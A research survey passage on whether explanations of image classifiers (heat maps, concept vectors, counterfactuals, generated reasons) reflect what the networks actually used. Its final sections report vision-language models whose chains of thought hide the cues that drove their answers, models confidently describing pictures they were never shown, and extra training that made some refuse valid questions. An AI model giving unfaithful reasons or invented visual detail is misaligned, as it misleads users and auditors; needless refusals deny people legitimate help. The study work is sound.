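These figures describe published medical research, and companies that sort holiday photographs may use other methods. Grad-CAM's lead is understandable because it needs one run of the network and no baseline, and it produces a smooth patch of colour that a doctor can compare with a visible lesion. These advantages don't show that it is the most faithful method. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular clinicians, attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM in healthcare research to their popularity rather than to systematic comparison.

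## Can a heat map be trusted to report what the classifier used?

A heat map is faithful if it matches what the network computed. Researchers cannot check this directly, because they do not already know which parts of a photograph the network used. Nor can they check it by comparing the map with a person's outline of the cat. *RISE* (2018), which introduced an attribution method and two common tests of heat maps, rejects such outlines as unfit for establishing the true cause of a model's decision. If a network answers "cat" because of the sofa, a faithful map highlights the sofa, not the area inside the outline.

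Heat maps need to be checked because different methods often disagree about the same prediction, as the experiment cited by Sarpong and Commey showed. Researchers test the maps indirectly by changing the network, the picture or the training data and seeing whether the result is what they would expect if the map were faithful.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles several popular kinds of heat map. In a photograph of a single animal, most of the strong edges lie on the animal, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

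They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail:

- **Parameter randomisation** replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the class scores down to the pixels. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned.
- **Data randomisation** shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network can only guess the labels of new pictures. If its maps resemble those of the properly trained network, they do not depend on the relation between pictures and labels.

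The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. The stripes and pointed ears that Guided Grad-CAM adds to the map for "tiger cat" may therefore come from the photograph itself, so their presence is poor evidence that the network used them.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its heat map for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the classifier's layers. The ranking of pixels by the size of their contributions also stayed similar, but when the ranking took account of whether contributions were positive or negative, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately.

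The cause is the multiplication by the pixel's own value, and the four-pixel classifier shows the same effect. Its weights for "cat", "dog" and "ship" differ, but the brightest pixel has the largest product, ignoring sign, for all three (−115.5, 300.3 and 57.75). Bright pixels tend to stand out whatever the weights are, and only the sign shows that the weights have changed. Sundararajan and Taly replied to Adebayo and colleagues that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone looking at a map that shows only sizes.

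Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the model does. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The usual measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor very small. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient has an advantage in this test that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

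There are also good reasons for a faithful map to stay partly the same when weights are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the class score cannot depend on the lake, whatever the weights above them, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' argument implies that random weights would give the weaker group the larger effect on the next unit only about 6 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, even the class scores before and after scrambling one layer can be clearly correlated.

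Binder and colleagues also ran a different test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measuring how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) substantially outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The method that had failed the randomisation test most clearly thus beat one that had passed. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to choose between two methods that pass.

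### Similar maps from different calculations

The map doesn't show everything that randomisation changes. Gradients and LRP both work backwards from the class score, passing shares along many routes through the network, and the map records only where the shares arrive. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats this backward calculation as a probability distribution over routes. It compares two distributions, p and q, using the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(pq)), which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no route in common.

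When the researchers scrambled trained networks from the top down, the distance jumped at the first scrambled layer and then stayed near its value for fully random networks. The maps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, LRP maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals even after every layer was scrambled. Across pictures, the similarity of the maps was almost unrelated to the similarity of the routes, with correlations no larger than 0.19.

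Two maps can therefore look alike even when very different calculations produced them. The randomisation test still counts against LRP, because the user sees only the map. Comparing the routes also falls short of retracing the decision, because they belong to the attribution method and not to the forward computation that produced the label.

### Planting the evidence

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the randomisation results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit, so a map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too. The maps could then be similar because of the pictures rather than any fault in the method.

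One way to test a heat map is to build a task in which the location of the evidence is known. In one such task, each picture contained two small photographs side by side in random order. One came from a group of acorns, espressos, bananas, ice creams and gondolas, and the other from a group of woks, cauliflowers, space heaters, payphones and baboons. The correct label always came from the first group, so a network could do well only by using that half. The trained network was about 77 per cent accurate. For an espresso beside a baboon, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. The same methods highlighted both halves for a random network and for one not trained on the task.

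In another task, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Again, both methods highlighted the right object for each network. By this standard, guided backpropagation passes, and there is no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

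Planted evidence comes closest to providing a correct answer to check a heat map against, but it shows only which half of the picture the network must have used, not which features of the espresso mattered. Yona and Greenfeld also present example maps without a score over a large set of pictures. The earlier result still stands, because on ordinary photographs a guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that randomisation is too weak a test to separate the many existing methods.

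### Deleting and inserting pixels

The two tests that *RISE* introduced are now standard. For deletion, a program removes pixels in the order of the map's ranking, highest first, and records the probability of the label after each step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small:

Deletion score = ∫₀¹ P(label | picture without its top fraction f of pixels) df

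Insertion runs the other way. The program starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

The two toy cat detectors show how much these scores depend on the network. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give both detectors the same map, half for whiskers and half for ears. When the two features are deleted one after the other, the cat score goes from 1 to 1 to 0 in model A, which needs only one of them, and from 1 to 0 to 0 in model B, which needs both. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the insertion scores are the same. The same map therefore looks worse for A than for B by deletion, but better by insertion. Deletion and insertion can be used to compare two maps of one network, but a difference in scores between two networks may be due to the networks rather than the maps.

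The tests can also rank methods differently. In a comparison on ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for a version of LRP. But that version of LRP tied with DeepLIFT for the best deletion score (lower is better), 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE. One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that the tests start from different images. Deletion starts from the real photograph, where concentrated maps do well. Insertion starts from a black picture, where spread-out maps do better because they add more of the surroundings early on. The paper favors deletion because at least the first steps stay close to a picture the network might really receive.

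A score means little unless we know what a random ranking would score. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random ranking in its insertion results for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Occlusion scored below the random ranking in three of four comparisons, for example 0.154 against 0.233. RISE scored far above it in all four.

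The most serious objection is that the altered pictures are unlike any in the training data. If a grey patch replaces the cat's face, the probability of "cat" may fall because the face was the evidence, or because the network responds unpredictably to grey patches. A classifier trained only on whole photographs has not learned to treat a grey patch as missing information, but different training can avoid this problem. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on text with words masked at random, so a masked word is a familiar input that stands for missing information.

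### Removing pixels and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a way to make the altered pictures familiar. Its test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each picture with a constant value.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered pictures, and repeat this several times to average out chance.
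4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after removing the same share of pixels at random.

If the pixels the map highlights are important, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing pixels at random. The researchers also checked the procedure on artificial data with a known order of importance, comparing the true ranking with a random one and a reversed one.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that some well-known methods did badly on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. For Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a relative of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and the researchers' own method did much better, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM led because its maps are smooth,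 and when they smoothed their own method's maps, the two performed about equally well. A small difference between two good methods in this test may therefore reflect how smooth their maps are.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly here, even though it satisfies the axioms it was designed to satisfy. Testing eight methods at five levels of removal, three times each, took 120 rounds of training, which would have been too much computation on ImageNet.

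Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the accuracy comes from a series of new networks, so it indicates which pixels carry information in the data more than which ones the original network used. If the original network relied on whiskers, and the map finds them and the program removes them all, a new network can learn to use ears instead, and the accuracy may not fall. The removal can even add information, because a network trained on thousands of images with cat-shaped grey holes can learn to recognize cats by the holes.

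Deleting pixels tests the original network on pictures unlike those it was trained on, while retraining on the altered pictures makes them familiar but produces a different network. No version of the removal test avoids both problems, so a heat-map method can do well on one version and badly on the other without either result being a mistake.

### An impossibility theorem

All these tests are experiments, and a better method might do better on them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large group of methods some questions have no reliable answer. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

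- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the baseline, or its average output if there are several baselines.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's share is what it would receive from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

With a single input, completeness alone fixes the answer, because the share has to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Take three models that score a patch by its brightness, from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0. The first rises steadily. The second rises to 1.5 at brightness 0.25 and then falls, and the third rises to 1 at brightness 0.25 and then stays level. For a patch of brightness 0.5, they compare as follows:

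| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Share | Score at 0.6 | Gradient at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Falling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The share is 1 in every row, so a user can't tell from it whether brightening the patch would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient is different in each of these cases. The share depends on how the model got from the baseline to 0.5, not on its behaviour near 0.5.

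The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Fix a picture, a feature and a small range δ around that feature's value. Let F⁰ be all the models that behave in one way within the range, such as rising, and F¹ all those that behave in another way, such as falling. The user sees only the attribution Φ and applies some rule h, which returns the probability of deciding that the model belongs to F¹. The rule's reliability is its worst performance on each group:

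Spec = min over F⁰ of [1 − h(Φ)], Sens = min over F¹ of h(Φ)

A perfect rule would have a value of 1 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every complete and linear method and every rule,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. For any attribution and any behaviour near the picture, the proof constructs a model that has both, so the user cannot infer the behaviour from the attribution.

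The theorem assumes that the baseline has values outside the small range, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can reproduce, and that the user knows nothing that would rule these functions out. The same methods work well for a linear model.

"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. For the simple models axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve and under some conditions on the baseline, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether a feature's attribution predicted what happened when they changed that feature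 by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. On pictures, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) were also close to guessing.

The picture experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. That is a severe test, since few people read a heat map to learn what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so using larger patches does not remove the problem. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values have no fixed total, though this is not evidence that Grad-CAM is more reliable.

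*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related result that it describes as bleaker. Its theorems show that linear attributions fail on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together. This fits the toy detectors, where separate numbers for whiskers and ears don't show whether the model needs one or both.

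How much a user can learn depends on how precisely they state the question. The gradient always shows correctly whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change many times and running the model each time. To find out whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can alter the watermark and watch the output. To test whether "cat" depended on the sofa, one can replace the sofa with other furniture. Someone has to think of the sofa first, and a heat map can suggest it, even if it cannot establish whether the classifier used it.

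### Audits from 2026

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied deletion tests to classifiers of silicon wafers. Each picture is a small chart of which chips on a wafer failed, and the label is one of nine patterns, such as a ring or a scratch. They trained four kinds of network and explained each with a method suited to its design. They used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its activations in a spatial grid. They also applied RISE to all four. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the label's probability high.

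The table gives deletion scores for one trained copy of each network on 198 pictures. Lower scores are better. "Zero" and "blur" are the values that replaced the deleted pixels.

| Network and its own method | Own method, zero | Own method, blur | RISE, zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
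| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

In the first column, the transformer's maps look about twice as faithful as the others, and the order was the same in all three training runs. Deletion scores also depend on the network, but differences between the classifiers are unlikely to explain the gap here, because all four networks score about the same with RISE (last column). The Grad-CAM maps themselves were poor. For ResNet18, they showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, and their rank correlation with the defective chips was only 0.037.

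But the ranking changes in the middle column, where blurring replaces zeros: ResNet18 comes first and ViT-Tiny drops to third. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the natural replacement for wafers, since it means "no chip here", while blurring can leave a compact defect partly visible. That is reasonable for wafers, but a photograph of a cat has no natural replacement value. RISE's excellent results also call for some caution, because RISE builds its maps by setting parts of the picture to zero, as the test does.

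The pattern changed again on photographs of manufactured goods, though this result comes from only one training run. ViT-Tiny's own maps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked, but they had the worst score on the deletion test, 0.770, against 0.413 for ResNet18. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of network, method and replacement value, and is not a fixed quality of Grad-CAM or any other method.

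Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar split in brain scans. They trained networks to distinguish three kinds of tumour, using 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. They gave one version extra training to make its Grad-CAM maps move consistently when the picture was flipped or cropped. The strongest point of the map then fell inside the tumour 36.0 per cent of the time instead of 27.2, and the share of the map's total inside the tumour rose from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 for both versions.

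A doctor would probably prefer the new maps, but a network could use information from outside the tumour and still produce a map centred on it. Earlier work had shown that in this collection you can predict the kind of tumour from parts of the scan outside it, for example from which slice the radiologists chose.

*Playing the Network Backward* shows the same trade-off within a single network, ViT-B/16. Its best method for locating the object placed 71 per cent of the map on it, compared with 64 per cent for the best existing methods. But that method did worse than a version of LRP designed for transformers on a deletion test covering the first 20 per cent of pixels, scoring 7.48 against 6.43 (lower is better). *Playing the Network Backward* notes that sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the object that the network used.

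### What a passed test supports

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, checked their heat maps more thoroughly than most studies that publish them. They made Grad-CAM maps for a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs, ran deletion and insertion tests, and scrambled the network's weights. They wrote that the result "confirms that predictions follow the signing hand".

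Each test supports a narrower statement. Passing the randomisation test means that the map depends on what the network learned. A good deletion score means that removing the highlighted pixels, with one particular replacement value, lowers the probability quickly. If the score also beats that of a random ranking, the highlighted pixels matter more than most. Together these results make it likely that the hand influences the label in the kind of picture tested. The background may also influence it, and the results apply to this network and method, not to Grad-CAM in general. An attacker can also alter a map without altering the label, so good results on ordinary pictures are not grounds for trusting a map from someone with a reason to mislead.

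The tests also don't establish which features of the hand the network uses. Its accuracy was 96.4 per cent when the same people could appear in the training and test pictures, and 85.2 per cent when Ahmed and Syfullah tested it on six people who were not in the training pictures. Some of what it had learned was therefore probably specific to the people in the training pictures, perhaps including the look of their hands. A map centred on the hand can't show whether the network recognised the sign or the person making it.

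## Can the reasons be given as concepts, changed pictures or sentences?

A heat map shows where in a photograph the evidence for a label may lie, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch on a cat's cheek could mark whiskers, the texture of fur, or the sharp edge between a pale cheek and a dark sofa. In DARPA's diagram, the promised explanation included the words "fur, whiskers, and claws". Researchers have tried to give such reasons by naming concepts, altering the picture or generating a sentence.

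### Units that match a word

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, searched convolutional networks for units that respond to things people have names for. They combined several collections of pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so one pixel can belong to "black", "leg" and "cat" at once. The method takes each unit in turn:

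1. Run all the pictures through the network and record how strongly the unit responds at each position.
2. Mark the positions with the strongest 0.5 per cent of these responses.
3. For each concept, compare the marked area M with the area L that carries the concept's label. The score is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, with both added up over all the pictures: Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
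4. Call the unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it if they overlap by about 8 per cent. But high scores are hard to get because step 2 marks so few pixels. If "cat" covers 5 per cent of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5 per cent of all pixels, all on cats, scores only 0.1.

In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, detectors for colours and textures dominated the early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. In a version trained to recognise places, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units in that last layer. For these units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by other people. For the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively, partly because the collection of automatic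 labels had few words for simple patterns.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of units match as many concepts as single units do. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new "unit" was a blend of all 256 old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. If the next layer undid the rotation, the class scores would be exactly the same, so two networks can give identical scores for every picture while one has detectors for five times as many concepts as the other. A network could therefore use whiskers even if no single unit detects them.

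*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that in *Network Dissection* only a small fraction of units passed the 0.04 threshold, even in ResNet, the most interpretable network tested. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. A match also doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, which may have little influence on the label, like the response to lettering in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car. Showing that a whisker unit contributed to "cat" would require switching it off and checking whether the score falls.

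### Directions that match a set of examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, dropped the requirement that a concept should occupy a single unit. They also let users define the concept themselves, by choosing pictures. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors, and works on a finished network:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and random pictures for contrast. Thirty pictures of a concept were sometimes enough.
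2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation.
3. Fit a linear separator, which is a flat boundary that divides the two sets as well as possible. The direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the concept's side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. Take a picture x of the class in question, such as "cat", and calculate how fast its class score h rises when the layer's activations move slightly in the direction v. This slope is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(x) · v.
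5. Repeat step 4 for many pictures of the class and report the share with a positive S.

An invented example for "whiskers" shows the arithmetic. The layer has only two units. The separator between pictures with whiskers and random pictures gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A second separator, fitted to two sets of random pictures, gives the meaningless direction (0.6, −0.8). Five photographs of cats produce these slopes:

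| Cat photograph | Gradient of the "cat" score | S for whiskers | S for the random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Moving towards whiskers raises the "cat" score in four photographs out of five, so the TCAV score is 0.8. But the random direction also gets 0.8. This can easily happen because the gradients for pictures of one class tend to be similar, so a direction that raises the score for one picture will often raise it for most of them. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. If whiskers keep scoring about 0.8 while random directions give 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, only whiskers pass. In a real network, "dotted" had a high score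 for the zebra class but failed this test.

On two widely used classifiers, stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine", as expected. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", which few people would want. For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then ran the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture itself. All four still recognised cabs well, and all had a high TCAV score for the cab picture. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied with the rate of wrong captions, and the TCAV score varied with that reliance.

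Heat maps of the same networks were much less informative. Fifty people looked at maps made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study was small, covering two map methods and three classes, but it tested what people learned from the maps, which deletion scores do not measure.

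### What the examples bring with them

A concept activation vector represents whatever separates the chosen pictures from the random ones. Nearly every photograph of whiskers also shows an animal's face, so the vector may represent furry faces, and a high score would then be weak evidence about whiskers. Kim and colleagues show the effect with deliberately loaded examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. Sorting pictures of neckties by similarity to a vector for "model women" put neckties worn by women first. They suggest using such rankings to spot biases in the chosen pictures.

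Concepts can also be correlated. The vectors for brown hair and black hair, for example, point in similar directions, so a score for one partly reflects the other. Kim and colleagues address this by separating a concept from similar concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures. The score then measures only whether the class depends on stripes more than on other textures. For whiskers, the best contrast would be the same cat faces with the whiskers retouched out.

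The TCAV score also has the gradient's problem with saturation. In model A, the toy detector that needs either whiskers or ears, whiskers would score 0 for cats that show both. A concept that raises the cat score only slightly in every cat photograph gets a perfect 1, because TCAV counts only whether S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 describes cats in general, but the photograph someone is asking about may be the third one, where moving towards whiskers lowers the cat score.

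TCAV is more useful for finding mistakes in a model than for explaining one answer. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm typical of level 2 had a relatively high TCAV score. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and a doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give that sign less weight.

### The smallest change that flips the label

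A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the label. Lawyers have taken an interest in this form because it requires no account of the network's inner workings. A program finds the changed picture x′ by minimising

L(f(x′), t) + λ d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, t is the new label and L is large when the classifier does not return t. The distance d measures how far x′ is from the original picture x, and λ sets how much closeness matters. Like training, the search uses gradients, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

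The answer depends on the choice of d, as the four-pixel classifier shows. Its picture has the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and "dog" leads "cat" by 534.7 points. Both of these changed pictures make "cat" win by 1.3 points:

| Changed picture | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56, 231, 9, 255 | 268 | 253 |
| 0, 127, 0, 116 | 298 | 166 |

The upper picture alters two of the four pixels and has the smaller total change. The lower one alters all four but is closer to the original in straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both are correct counterfactuals, but someone who sees only the upper picture would not learn that the two brightest pixels mattered.

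For a full-sized photograph, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer is often invisible. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by one step out of 255 moves the gap between two class scores by 0.0001. Changing every number by one step in the direction that favours the other class then moves the gap by 15 points, far more than the 1.9 points that separated "car" from "cat" in Stanford's example. Changing 1 per cent of the numbers by 100 steps each, enough to alter an ear, produces a picture ten times as far from the original in straight-line distance as the first one. A search for the smallest change therefore tends to find faint noise over the whole picture rather than a different ear.

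Such pictures are known as adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues made a noise image that a classifier labelled "zebra" with 100 per cent confidence. They also imperceptibly altered a photograph of something else so that the classifier labelled it "zebra" with 99 per cent confidence. Invisible noise is a faithful counterfactual because it does flip the label, and it shows that the classifier responds to patterns people cannot see. But two photographs that look identical won't help a user who wants to know why the classifier said "cat".

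### Whose knowledge does a realistic change show?

Researchers keep the changed picture realistic with a generator, a second network trained on many photographs. The generator turns a list of numbers z into a picture G(z), and the program searches over z instead of pixels. Every candidate then looks roughly like a photograph, so the search cannot easily produce faint noise. The result might be a cat whose snout lengthens and whose ears fold until the classifier returns "dog".

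The generator largely determines what changes in the picture, although the classifier assigns the new label. Suppose the generator has learned that whiskers and pointed ears go together, and removes both. The score falls from 1 to 0 for model A, which needs only one of the features, and for model B, which needs both. The two models therefore get the same changed picture, just as they got the same Shapley values. Changed pictures also cannot reveal evidence that the generator is unable to draw, such as a faint watermark the classifier relies on.

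Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the classifier can separate the two contributions. Restoring the ears brings model A back to 1 and leaves model B at 0. This requires edits that change only one thing, which are easier to produce with image editors that follow written instructions, such as "replace the red light with a green one". *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses two such editors and checks the results with purpose-written software. An edit passes if more than 10 per cent of the pixels in the target area change and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside it do. On 128 edits, the software agreed with one human judge 90 per cent of the time and with another 95 per cent, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. The edits therefore usually match the instructions. But the 30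 per cent limit allows a good deal of the background to change too, along with any evidence it contained.

### Sentences written to sound right

In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues built one of the first systems to attach a written reason to an image label. The system received the features of a bird photograph and the predicted species. They trained it to write sentences that resembled people's descriptions of the bird and distinguished the species from others. The sentences could therefore name visible, typical features, but the training didn't test whether the classifier had used them.

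In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) openly gave up that aim. They wanted a program that plays the arcade game Frogger to give the reasons a human player would give. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, producing 225 pairs of moves and remarks, which the researchers turned into rules for generating more sentences. A translation network then learned to map the state of the game, the move and the resulting state to a sentence. It produced the right kind of sentence in 69 to 80 per cent of test cases, depending on the level, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always choosing the most common kind.

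In a second study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. One gave these human-sounding reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants rated the robot that gave reasons the most satisfying, and one compared it to a friend. Yet the translation network receives no information about how the player program chose its move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same sentence. Ehsan and colleagues accept this and recommend other methods where accuracy matters.

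In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) argue that words or pictures supplied with an answer do not by themselves explain it. In their example, a system lists objects in a photograph, and the user concludes that the place must be a factory. The user does that reasoning, and another user might connect the same words differently. The sentence "It has fur, whiskers, and claws" likewise leaves the reader to infer "cat" from those features.

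### Models that answer and explain

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, so a user can ask the same network for both the label and the reason. However, the reason is still generated text, and it need not depend on whatever produced the label. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and may influence it.

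Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether this reasoning mentions things that demonstrably affected the answer. They asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and added a cue that pointed to the right answer in one version and the wrong one in the other. The cue was a written hint, a hint inside the picture or a thicker box around one object. If the answer follows the cue, faithful reasoning should mention it. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cue much more often than the other models, which effectively never did. But these models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness.

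The contrast was sharper with two collections of real photographs. One shows water birds and land birds, sometimes against the wrong background, and every model acknowledged relying on the background in a significant share of cases. The other shows celebrities, among whom blond hair is more common in women. Many models mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason for its answer about hair colour. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention the cues that sound like reasonable evidence. If so, stated reasons are least reliable for cues that sound unreasonable, such as gender, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

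### Reasons for pictures that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. The models still confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Their descriptions, which included car number plates and medical findings, looked like those they give of real pictures. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without any pictures.

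Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It answered new questions of the same kind better than all the frontier models tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It did this by exploiting patterns in the wording, yet some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A detailed visual reason is therefore poor evidence that the model used the picture. The experiment does not show that models ignore pictures they do receive. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes extra training that reduced the rate of answers based on absent or wrong pictures from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent across ten base models, but the models sometimes refused to answer questions about valid pictures. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong pictures of the right general kind, which users are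 also least likely to notice.

### Rules and forecasts that can be checked

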